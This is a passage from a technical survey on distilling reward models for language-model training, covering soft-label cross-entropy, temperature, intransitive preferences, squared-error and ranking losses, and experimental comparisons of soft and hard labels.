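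Xing proves that the scores that reproduce a set of preference probabilities are unique up to one added constant if a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. But if a prompt has four responses and the dataset compares only A with B and C with D, each pair has its own constant, and the loss does not determine whether A should score higher than C.

Training with this loss therefore does not make scores comparable across prompts. For example, a developer who keeps every response with a score above 4 would keep all three responses using the student's scores and none using the teacher's, although the two models agree on every preference. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt is safe, because the constant is the same for all of them.

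Adding a constant to every score for a prompt mostly doesn't harm reinforcement learning either. It changes the policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount whatever the policy writes, so the best policy stays the same. Algorithms that subtract the average score of several responses to the same prompt remove the constant exactly. In PPO, the value model has to learn the constant, and large differences between prompts can make training noisier until it does.

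A trained student's constants aren't random, since one network scores every prompt, but they can still vary with features such as prompt length. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, compares the average reward on the longer and shorter halves of the prompts in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, for seventeen released models. The averages alone can't show whether a gap reflects an arbitrary constant that varies with length or worse answers to longer prompts.

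One remedy is reward centring, which *ToolRM* (2025) uses for reward models that judge whether a language model has called software tools correctly. The usual form adds a small penalty to the loss,

η(r_S(x,a) + r_S(x,b))²,

where r_S is the student's score and η is now a small positive weight. For a single pair scored 7 and 6, the penalty is zero at 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same difference. With three or more responses to a prompt, it also shrinks the differences slightly. If the student scores them 1, 0 and −1, the sums for the three pairs are 1, 0 and −1, and bringing the scores closer together would reduce the penalty. This is a reason to keep η small.

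Centring keeps scores in a convenient range but doesn't make them comparable across prompts. A pair of excellent answers to one prompt and a pair of terrible answers to another are both centred on zero. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would supply the missing information, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that the Bradley–Terry model allows them. A teacher reward model trained only on same-prompt pairs can't supply useful labels for these comparisons, because the constant added to its scores for each prompt is also arbitrary.

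The constant matters more when the student is a language model read as a reward model. Its score difference depends only on how likely one response is relative to the other, so if both become a hundred times less likely, the loss stays the same. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones absent from the training data. This shift changes what the model writes, whereas in a separate scorer it would only change an arbitrary number. In practice, *Beyond RLHF* adds a KL penalty that limits such shifts by keeping the student near its starting model.

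### Temperature

When both models use a temperature τ, the gradient becomes

dL/dΔ_S = (p_S − p_T)/τ,

which is zero when Δ_S = Δ_T, so the student keeps the teacher's score scale whatever the temperature. Softening only the teacher, as calibration does, moves the minimum to Δ_S = Δ_T/τ. With Δ_T = 4 and τ = 4, the student then learns a difference of 1 instead of 4, and its rewards count for a quarter as much against the KL penalty in policy training.

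A higher temperature also weakens the gradient. With Δ_T = 4 and Δ_S = 0, it is −0.482 at τ = 1 and −0.058 at τ = 4. For small z, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so at high temperatures

dL/dΔ_S ≈ (Δ_S − Δ_T)/(4τ²).

Hinton and colleagues recommend multiplying the soft-label loss by τ² for this reason, and *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) still describes this as the convention. In the example, the factor brings the gradient at τ = 4 back to −0.92. It matters when the objective has a second term, such as a loss on hard labels or a centring penalty, because without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms. With the soft-label loss alone, the factor acts like a change of learning rate, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients automatically, largely cancel it.

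Softening both models leaves the minimum where it was, but it makes a difference when the student is too small to match every pair. At τ = 1, errors on close pairs add much more to the loss. Overshooting the teacher's score difference by 1 adds 0.120 if Δ_T = 0, but only 0.007 if Δ_T = 4. A high temperature evens out these penalties, and in the limit the loss becomes squared error on the score differences.

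One argument for leaving the penalties uneven is that hard-label training hardly distinguishes a score difference of 6 from one of 8, so large differences from a teacher trained that way may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues made a similar argument about classifiers, and their experiments on handwritten digits give it some support. With at least 300 units in each hidden layer, the student did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. They took this as a sign that a small student benefits from ignoring the most extreme scores. These temperatures can't be used to choose τ for a reward model, because a preference pair has two outcomes rather than ten.

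### When no scores can match the teacher

An LLM judge that compares each pair separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The student cannot match all three labels, because its score differences, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, must add up to zero. Matching the labels would require each difference to be log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, for a total of 2.54.

Xing proves the general rule that scores matching every label exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes an equivalent condition, the product rule, which requires the chance of a cycle to equal the chance of the same cycle in reverse. Here the two chances are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3³ = 0.027.

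The student minimizes the loss by giving all three responses the same score, which makes every p_S equal to 0.5. The pair A–B then contributes a gradient of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 to A's score, and the pair C–A contributes +0.2, so the two cancel. The gradients for B and C cancel in the same way. Since the loss is convex in the scores, this point is the minimum. The loss on each pair is log 2 ≈ 0.693, of which 0.611 is the teacher's entropy and the remaining 0.082 or so is the KL divergence.

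A perfect cycle gives the student tied scores, but less symmetrical labels can give it the wrong ranking. In an example from Xing, the labels prefer A to B and A to C, each with probability 0.60, and B to C with probability 0.88. A wins both of its comparisons, so there is no cycle of winners. But no scores can match all three log-odds, which are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The first and third would put A ahead of C by 2.4 instead of 0.4. With equal numbers of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the student ranks B first although the teacher prefers A to B. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) gives the same warning about rankings from this kind of fit, and separates each set of comparisons into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part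 that they can't.

The choice of training pairs can also hide the problem. If the dataset contains the A–B and B–C pairs from the 0.7 cycle but omits the C–A pair, the student can match both labels exactly, with zero divergence. It then gives C a 0.16 probability of beating A, while the teacher gives 0.7.

It is less clear how common such inconsistencies are. Xing looked for them in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the sum of the squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But fitting the votes with a single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, compared with 0.12 bits in the 0.7 cycle. These votes rank whole models,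 averaged over many users and prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often an LLM judge's preferences among three responses to one prompt are inconsistent. A developer can check this by having the judge compare all three pairs in a sample of triples and adding up the log-odds.

### A training loop

Computing log(1 − p_S) directly fails when p_S rounds to 1. With softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), an equivalent form avoids the problem:

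L = softplus(Δ_S) − p_T Δ_S.

The loop below uses this form with the same temperature τ for both models. A separate temperature, `tau_cal`, is fitted on human labels to calibrate the teacher and applies only to the teacher. The loop subtracts the entropy from the loss it records, so a student that matched the teacher perfectly would have a recorded loss of zero.

Training settings vary. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained their reward models on soft labels for two to three passes over the data, until loss and accuracy levelled off, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 pairs for summarisation.

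```
# Label each pair once. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
for each pair (x, a, b):
    d_T = (teacher(x, a) - teacher(x, b)) / tau_cal
    # for an LLM judge: d_T = log_odds(x, a, b) / tau_cal
    save d_T with the pair, in 32-bit precision

# Train the student.
for each pass over the data:
    for each random batch of pairs (x, a, b, d_T):
        d_S  = student(x, a) - student(x, b)
        p_T  = sigmoid(d_T / tau)

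        loss    = softplus(d_S / tau) - p_T * d_S / tau
        entropy = softplus(d_T / tau) - p_T * d_T / tau

        record mean(loss - entropy)        # the KL divergence
        objective = tau^2 * mean(loss)
        update the student's weights to reduce objective
```

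## Matching score differences or whole rankings instead

A student can also copy the teacher's score differences without turning them into probabilities. The usual loss for this is the squared error, (Δ_S − Δ_T)². Both this loss and soft-label cross-entropy are minimized at Δ_S = Δ_T, provided that the cross-entropy uses the same temperature for both models. A student flexible enough to match the teacher on every pair would therefore learn the same score differences from either loss. Real students don't match the teacher on many pairs, and the loss determines which of those errors training reduces first.

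### Squared error as the high-temperature limit

At a high temperature τ, the gradient of the soft-label loss is approximately (Δ_S − Δ_T)/(4τ²). Integrating with respect to Δ_S gives

L ≈ H(p_T) + (Δ_S − Δ_T)²/(8τ²).

The constant of integration is the teacher's entropy, because the loss equals that entropy when Δ_S = Δ_T. The rest of the loss, which the student can reduce, is the KL divergence. Multiplied by the usual factor τ², it approaches (Δ_S − Δ_T)²/8 as τ grows. For Δ_T = 4 and Δ_S = 0, the limit is 2, and the exact values are 0.60 at τ = 1, 1.78 at τ = 4 and 1.96 at τ = 10.

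At τ = 1, the two losses are still related when the student's error is small. A second-order expansion around Δ_S = Δ_T gives

D(p_T ‖ p_S) ≈ ½ p_T(1 − p_T)(Δ_S − Δ_T)².

Cross-entropy behaves like a squared error with weight p_T(1 − p_T), which is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 at Δ_T = 2, 0.018 at Δ_T = 4 and 0.0025 at Δ_T = 6. Plain squared error weights every pair equally.

Cross-entropy on probabilities and squared error on score differences diverge most on saturated pairs, where the teacher's probability is close to 0 or 1. If the teacher's score difference is 8 and the student's is 6, their probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.9975, and cross-entropy is only 0.0015 above its minimum. On a tied pair, where the teacher's difference is 0, the same error of 2 adds 0.43, almost 300 times as much. The squared error is 4 in both cases.

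Whether that equal treatment helps depends on what the teacher's large differences mean. If the teacher is a reward model trained on hard labels, they may be mostly noise. But if it is an LLM judge that scores responses from 1 to 10, an 8-point gap separates an excellent answer from a useless one, and a 6-point gap means a noticeably smaller difference in quality.

Squared error is also more sensitive to the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives one pair a score difference of 20 and the student's difference is 0. The squared-error gradient, 2(Δ_S − Δ_T), is −40, compared with −2 for a pair whose teacher difference is 1. The cross-entropy gradient never exceeds 1 in size.

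The two losses also average a noisy teacher differently. If a teacher scores the same pair many times and the score difference is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, squared error trains the student toward the mean difference, 4, while cross-entropy trains it toward the mean probability, 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.1.

Fitting the log-odds by squared error doesn't correct inconsistent labels. In Xing's example with three responses, it gives scores of about 1.07 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, so the student still wrongly ranks B first.

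### Distilling a reward model into a policy

Much of the work on squared error uses a language model as the student and reads its probabilities as scores. The starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on hard labels without a separate reward model. If π is the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model it started from, DPO defines

Δ_S = β [log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))],

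where β is the strength of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective from which DPO derives, and minimises the hard-label loss.

As with any hard-label loss, widening the gap between the winner's and loser's implicit rewards always lowers DPO's loss. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a flexible model trained on pairs that share no responses, this loss is at its lowest whenever every losing response has probability zero and every winner has a probability above zero. A winner's probability could be one in a billion, with almost all the rest on responses that nobody compared. A larger β slows the approach to this state but doesn't prevent it.

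They also analyze a toy model that ignores word order. When DPO trains it on a single pair of equally long responses, probability shifts from the winner towards strings that repeat one word, the word whose count in the winner most exceeds its count in the loser.

To fix this, they first train an ordinary reward model, then fit Δ_S to its score differences by squared error, which makes the targets finite. With β = 0.5 and Δ_T = 1, the bracket in the formula must equal 2, so training raises the odds of a over b by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 and then stops.

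Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes this loss is the one RLHF aims for, with the highest reward after the KL penalty. The proof requires that π_ref can produce any response and that the training pairs cover every possible pair of responses, but it doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. It works because a student that matches every difference has a score equal to the teacher's plus a constant for each prompt, and only the optimal policy has that property. The same reasoning holds for any loss whose only minimum is at Δ_S = Δ_T, including soft-label cross-entropy when the teacher's scores are finite. The theorem therefore supports distillation but gives no reason to prefer squared error.

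A single reward model may be wrong, so they also propose a pessimistic version that uses several. It looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the starting model, after the KL penalty, under the least favourable reward model in the set. They show that, among the policies that are optimal for a single reward model in the set, the solution is the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. In practice, the loss for each batch is the squared error against whichever reward model the student already fits best, plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A small set may contain no good reward model, while a very large one keeps the policy near the starting model because almost any change scores poorly under at least one reward model.

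Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for both the reward models and the policies. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, relabelled all the pairs with it and later used it to grade the policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, so some sets misleadingly favoured short summaries.

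When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. IPO, a relative of DPO, also uses squared error but with the same target difference on every pair, so squared error alone doesn't explain the gain. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best. That reward model learned from the same biased pairs as DPO, so distillation didn't draw on any extra data.

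With a constant target, adding a comparison that agrees with the others can also shrink the fitted gap between two responses. Suppose C beats B, B beats A, and every target difference is 1. With only these two pairs, the fitted gap between C and A is 2. Adding the pair in which C beats A, again with a target of 1, shrinks the best-fit gap to 1.33. Real score differences avoid this problem. If the teacher scores C, B and A at 2, 1 and 0, the target for the third pair is 2, and the gap stays at 2.

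The pessimistic version with five reward models generally did best on the sets that favoured short summaries. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the five models on data with different length preferences, so they knew in advance which bias to guard against. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons without an added bias, the gains nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the distilled policy beat the starting model in 65.6% of cases, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. When compared directly, distillation from one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of cases. The five-model version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. Fisch and colleagues didn't train a policy on soft-label cross-entropy with the same teacher, so we can't tell from these experiments which distillation loss is better.

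### The statistical argument for cross-entropy

*Beyond RLHF* objects to the use of squared error in REBEL, a 2024 method that fits a policy's log-probability ratios to reward differences. According to the paper, the statistics of preferences give no reason to choose squared error over, say, absolute error.

The paper's alternative assumes that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model in which each response's strength is its probability under an ideal language model, raised to a power. A reward model fitted to comparisons then estimates the preference probabilities, and averaging the hard-label loss over votes drawn from these estimates gives the cross-entropy against p_T. The KL divergence between pair probabilities therefore follows from the preference model, and no distance has to be chosen separately.

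Squared error is the maximum likelihood loss if the teacher's score difference equals the correct one plus normally distributed noise with the same variance on every pair. Equal variance is implausible for a teacher trained on votes. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.2 when the true probability is 0.5, but 0.7 when it is 0.98. The best weight for each squared error is the inverse of its noise variance. That inverse is proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the weight that cross-entropy applies near its minimum.

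The argument is much weaker when the teacher's errors don't follow this pattern. A judge's score on a 10-point scale may be off by about a point whether the gap is 1 or 7, and then equal weights make sense. The choice also matters little when all the differences are small, because the weight p(1 − p) only varies from 0.20 to 0.25 for differences between −1 and 1. Some developers also need large differences to be accurate. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy changes its log-odds between two responses in proportion to the score difference, so an error of 2 shifts those log-odds by the same amount whether the difference is small or large.

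Cross-entropy did slightly better than REBEL in the experiments in *Beyond RLHF*. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter student to human-written references in 73.8% of cases with cross-entropy and 71.0% with REBEL. For a 6.9-billion-parameter student, the figures were 83.9% and 82.5%. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.5 points.

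A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the student and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, cross-entropy had a length-corrected win rate of 54.5% against 52.0%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 41.9% against 39.8%. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades conversations out of 10, the scores were 8.18 and 8.17.

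Besides the loss, the two methods differ in how they use the student's log-probabilities. REBEL measures them relative to the starting model, while the cross-entropy method uses them directly and adds a separate KL penalty. Part of the gain could come from this difference. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) provides a cleaner way to organise such comparisons. It writes DPO, IPO, Fisch and colleagues' method and several others as one objective, in which the measure of distance between the policy's score difference and the teacher's can be swapped. It covers two options, squared error and a KL divergence between pair probabilities.

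### Judge scores as margins

*RM-Distiller* uses an LLM judge as the teacher and a separate scorer as the student. Four open models generated responses to 10,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, without human annotations. GPT-4o compared two responses to each prompt and scored both from 1 to 10. The student, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained with a squared-error loss to match the difference between the two scores.

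The full method has two further parts, one of which is a set of refined pairs. The teacher explains what is wrong with the losing response, then edits it as little as possible to make a better one. For example, if the response falsely claims that L[0] returns the last element of a Python list, the teacher changes only the index, to L[-1]. The two responses then have almost the same length and style, so the student can't tell them apart by surface features.

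The teacher scores the edited response in the same conversation, with the original's score as a fixed reference. The other part is a language-modelling regulariser, in which the student keeps its next-token prediction layer and also trains on the teacher's written answers, so that it retains its general knowledge of language while it learns to score.

The complete method averaged 79.5 on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. A student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts as hard labels scored 70.3. GPT-4o itself, prompted as a judge, scored 82.4.

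The researchers added the three parts one at a time, with two different teachers:

| Training method | GPT-4o teacher, RewardBench | GPT-4o teacher, RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B teacher, RewardBench | Qwen3-14B teacher, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Squared error on score differences | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Refined pairs added | 76.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
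| Language-modelling regulariser added | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |

Squared error contributed 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained on RewardBench with GPT-4o as the teacher, and 3.9 of 8.4 with Qwen3-14B. The order in which the parts were added may affect these shares.

RM-Bench includes a hard subset in which the worse response has the more attractive style. With GPT-4o as the teacher, squared error raised accuracy on this subset from 13.6% to 19.0%, and the refined pairs raised it to 34.6%. The refined pairs also lowered accuracy on the easy subset, where style and quality agree, from 90.9% to 79.8%. Both changes would be expected if the student had come to rely less on style, although 34.6% is still well below chance.

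Some of the benefit may come from more data, because the researchers added the refined pairs to the original ones. The way the teacher scored the refined pairs also mattered. When Qwen3-14B scored them without the reference score and the editing history, the student averaged 75.8, about the same as the 75.7 it reached without refined pairs. When Qwen3-14B had both, the student averaged 78.7. The researchers explain that the teacher otherwise gives tied scores to such similar responses. But a teacher whose input includes a conversation about improving a response may also raise the score for that reason alone.

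The regulariser's effect depended on its weight. With GPT-4o as the teacher, a weight of 0.2 raised the RewardBench average from 76.8 to 79.5, whereas 0.3 lowered it to 76.0. The researchers compared the weights on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen weight performs.

*RM-Distiller* also compares squared error with other losses on the same pairs. One baseline, published as LSAM, is soft-label cross-entropy with p_T equal to the logistic function of the judge's score difference. Another uses the score difference as a margin that the student should exceed, and a third trains the student to predict each response's score separately, using squared error.

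| Loss | GPT-4o teacher, RewardBench | GPT-4o teacher, RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B teacher, RewardBench | Qwen3-14B teacher, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label cross-entropy | 71.6 | 56.8 | 72.5 | 57.9 |
| Hard labels with a margin | 70.4 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 60.2 |
| Squared error on single scores | 74.5 | 55.7 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Squared error on score differences | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |

Squared error on score differences beat soft-label cross-entropy by 0.5 to 3.2 points in all four columns, but it didn't beat every alternative in every column. The results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

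The comparison also puts cross-entropy at a disadvantage because the baseline's formula has no temperature. A judge's gap of 3 points becomes a probability of 0.95, and a gap of 6 becomes 0.9975, so many of the soft labels must have been nearly hard. Nobody had checked that a gap of 3 points means a 95% chance of being preferred. At τ = 3, the same gap would give 0.73, and at higher temperatures applied to both models, the baseline would turn into the squared-error loss. The result is better read as a warning against using raw judge scores as log-odds than as evidence against cross-entropy in general. That reading also fits the opposite result in *Beyond RLHF*, where the teachers were reward models whose scores already served as log-odds.

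In a second, labelled setting, the researchers kept the dataset's own response pairs and preference labels, but used only the pairs on which the teacher agreed with the label. The teacher therefore supplied the size of each preference but could not reverse its direction. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the full method scored 83.6 and soft-label cross-entropy scored 77.0. With Qwen3-14B, the scores were 84.5 and 79.3. Hard labels scored 73.8. The results list the same hard-label student for both teachers, so it may have trained without the agreement filter, which could explain part of its deficit. The paper reports no result for squared error alone in this setting.

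### Rankings of several responses

When a prompt has more than two responses, a loss can compare all of them at once. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* does this for squared error with a leave-one-out version, which measures each response's score relative to the average score of the others. This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. It differs little from comparing responses in pairs, because the loss equals the sum of the squared errors over all pairs, up to a fixed factor.

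A probabilistic loss needs a model of rankings, such as Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry by filling one place at a time. Each response takes first place with probability proportional to e raised to its score, and second place is then filled in the same way from the remaining responses. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A takes first place with probability 0.67, and B then takes second with probability 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.49, while the reverse ranking has probability 0.02.

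*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this model in a method called Preference-Aligned Distillation. The teacher and student are both language models, and a response's score is its average log-probability per token. The student generates four responses to each prompt. The teacher and student each assign a probability to each of the 24 possible rankings, and training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two.

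A language model's log-probability for a response is a poor measure of quality because it also reflects how common the phrasing is. Gu and colleagues therefore also ask the teacher, as a multiple-choice question, which of the four responses is best. The teacher's score for each response gives 20% weight to its average log-probability and 80% to the logarithm of the probability that the teacher chooses it.

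This loss did better than one that trains only on the teacher's top ranking, when both used the same scores. With Gemma-2-9B as the teacher and Gemma-2-2B as the student, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 39.5% before training to 46.1% with the top ranking alone and 49.6% with all 24 rankings. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses. Across five combinations of teacher and student, this loss was ahead by 0.9 to 3.5 points.

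The multiple-choice scores mattered more than the choice of loss. Without them, the same student reached only 40.4% with the single ranking and 41.6% with the full distribution.

Distilling whole rankings instead of pairs adds no information when the teacher scores every response. For responses A, B and C, the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C determine the score differences, and therefore the probability of every ranking. A student that matches the pairwise probabilities also matches the ranking probabilities. The two losses differ only in how they weight the errors of a student that can't match the teacher exactly.

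A test by Gu and colleagues suggests this difference is small. The number of rankings grows factorially, from 24 for four responses to 479 million for twelve, so they also split the responses into smaller groups and trained on them in successive rounds. Splitting four responses into two pairs, which makes the loss pairwise, gave a win rate of 48.9%, against 49.4% for one group of four. With twelve responses, three groups of four did slightly better than a single group, 52.7% against 51.6%, and took 20% less computing time. The comparison isn't exact, because a student trained in rounds has already improved before the later rounds begin. Splitting also discards comparisons between responses in different groups.

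### Squared error on probabilities

A last option is squared error on the preference probabilities, (p_S − p_T)², which is the Brier score with a soft label in place of a hard one. Like cross-entropy, it leads the student to the mean probability when the teacher is noisy, and like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it has an upper limit. Its gradient is

2(p_S − p_T) p_S(1 − p_S).

The last two factors are close to zero when the student is very confident, even if it is wrong. The table compares the gradients of four losses on a single pair at τ = 1. The squared error on score differences is divided by 8, as in the high-temperature limit.

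| Δ_T | Δ_S | Cross-entropy | Squared error on score differences | Squared error on probabilities | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 6 | −0.002 | −0.500 | −0.00001 | −0.0007 |
| 2 | −6 | −0.878 | −2.000 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

In the last row, the student strongly prefers the wrong response. Cross-entropy and squared error on score differences both correct this strongly, while the two bounded losses barely change it, which can be an advantage if the teacher's label is wrong. A newly added scoring layer usually starts with differences near zero, where the bounded losses still train well. A language model interpreted as a reward model can start with strong preferences, so cross-entropy is safer for it.

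## Whether soft labels train better reward models than hard labels

A hard label can record either one person's vote or whichever response the teacher scores higher. A vote is partly random. If 73% of people prefer the first response, 27% of votes still go to the second, and soft labels remove this noise. The teacher's hard labels don't have this randomness, but they turn probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99 both into 1. Training on the probabilities instead preserves the strength of each preference. Most of the theory is about votes, although a developer who already has a teacher usually has to choose between its hard labels and its probabilities.

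### The same average with less variance

A vote that favours the first response with probability p gives the same average gradient as a soft label of p, but the gradient from a single vote has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.73, the variance is 0.197 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The average gradient for a student that starts undecided is −0.23, so the standard deviation is almost twice its size. At p = 0.99, the variance is 0.01. Soft labels therefore remove much more noise from close pairs than from pairs with a clear winner.

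*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result for classifiers. The average training loss estimates the loss on all possible examples. This estimate is unbiased with either hard labels or the true probabilities, but the true probabilities never give it a higher variance. For a preference pair, the losses for "the first response won" and "the second response won" differ by Δ_S, so using a random vote instead of the true probability p adds p(1 − p)Δ_S² to the variance of the pair's loss. The remaining variance comes from which pairs are in the dataset, and soft labels can't reduce it.

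Menon and colleagues also ran a small test with known true probabilities, training a logistic regression to classify points drawn from two overlapping ten-dimensional Gaussians. They used between 5 and 500 training examples and repeated each size 100 times. With few examples, training on the true probabilities gave noticeably better accuracy than training on hard labels, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. The loss has the same form as in reward modelling, but the true probabilities aren't available there, and a real teacher can only estimate them.

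*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) applies the argument to preference pairs. It allows labels between 0 and 1, for ties or for verdicts such as "slightly better". Individual labels can be wrong, but they must be unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the true preference probability.

You can turn any soft label into a hard one by drawing a winner with the probability it gives. This leaves the average label unchanged and adds only noise. The paper proves that finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs. The same analysis covers distillation, where the reduction in variance comes with an extra term for the teacher's bias.

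### Bias in the teacher

Real teachers are biased, and having them label more examples doesn't remove the bias. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the loss the student trains on and the true loss. One part of the bound is a variance divided by the number of examples. The other part grows with the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and doesn't depend on the number of examples. They caution that this is only an upper bound and may be loose, so a teacher with poor probabilities won't necessarily produce a poor student.

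Suppose 73% of people prefer the first response in a pair. The average of 100 votes has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27/100) ≈ 0.044. A teacher that gives 0.78 is off by 0.05, so the 100 votes are slightly more accurate. With about 79 votes, the two would be equally accurate. The table separates the noise from the bias and adds two other possible targets.

| Target | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
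|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Average of 100 votes | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Teacher's probability, off by 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Teacher's choice as a hard label | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Constant 0.9 for the teacher's choice | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Equating one soft label with 79 votes overstates the value of the teacher's labels, because a student applies what it learns from one pair to others. Suppose the teacher overstates the longer response's chance of winning by 0.05 in each of 10,000 similar pairs. With one vote per pair, the errors in the votes are independent, and the standard error of their average is only 0.0044. The teacher's average error is still 0.05, so the votes measure the effect of length about eleven times as accurately. If the teacher's errors followed no pattern, they would average out too. Soft labels are therefore most useful when there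 are few votes. When there are many, the main reason to prefer votes is that the teacher may repeat the same error across many pairs.

A more accurate teacher does not necessarily produce better probabilities. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth, from 8 layers to 56, and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities had worse log-loss and calibration. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a survey of the theory, draws the same conclusion from this work. For reward models, this suggests choosing a teacher by its cross-entropy on human labels it hasn't trained on, because benchmark accuracy measures only how often the teacher picks the right response.

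### Experiments with preference pairs

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* tested the variance argument by changing how finely the labels recorded the teacher's probabilities while keeping the teacher, the response pairs and the student the same. Students trained on finer labels did better on data like the training set and on other data.

However, the hard labels in this test were drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of τ = 20/3. At that temperature, a score difference of 4 gives a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.98 at τ = 1, so the drawn label contradicts the teacher's preference 35% of the time. A developer would be unlikely to add that noise deliberately. The comparison supports the claim that soft labels beat noisy labels with the same average, but it doesn't show whether they beat hard labels that always pick the response the teacher scores higher.

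*RM-Distiller* comes closer to answering that question because its hard labels were the teacher's verdicts. On the same pairs, training on soft labels with cross-entropy scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than training on hard labels, across two teachers and two benchmarks. The gains are consistent in direction but small, and the soft labels came from uncalibrated judge scores.

Soft labels did worse in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments used no teacher model. The training data came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, where people rated each comparison on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The soft-label baseline, which follows a method Apple researchers described in 2024, assigns a fixed probability to each strength of preference, for example 0.95 to the strongest and 0.65 to the weakest.

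Afsharrad and colleagues' own method instead learns thresholds on the score difference. A difference above the highest threshold might correspond to "significantly better", and one between the two middle thresholds to "about equal". Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the ratings people gave as probable as possible. Two further baselines use hard labels but also account for the strength of preference. One requires a larger score difference for stronger preferences, as Llama 2 did, and the other gives those pairs more weight in the loss. The table lists average accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

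| Dataset and base model | Fixed soft labels | Margin | Weighted loss | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 69.4 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 80.7 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

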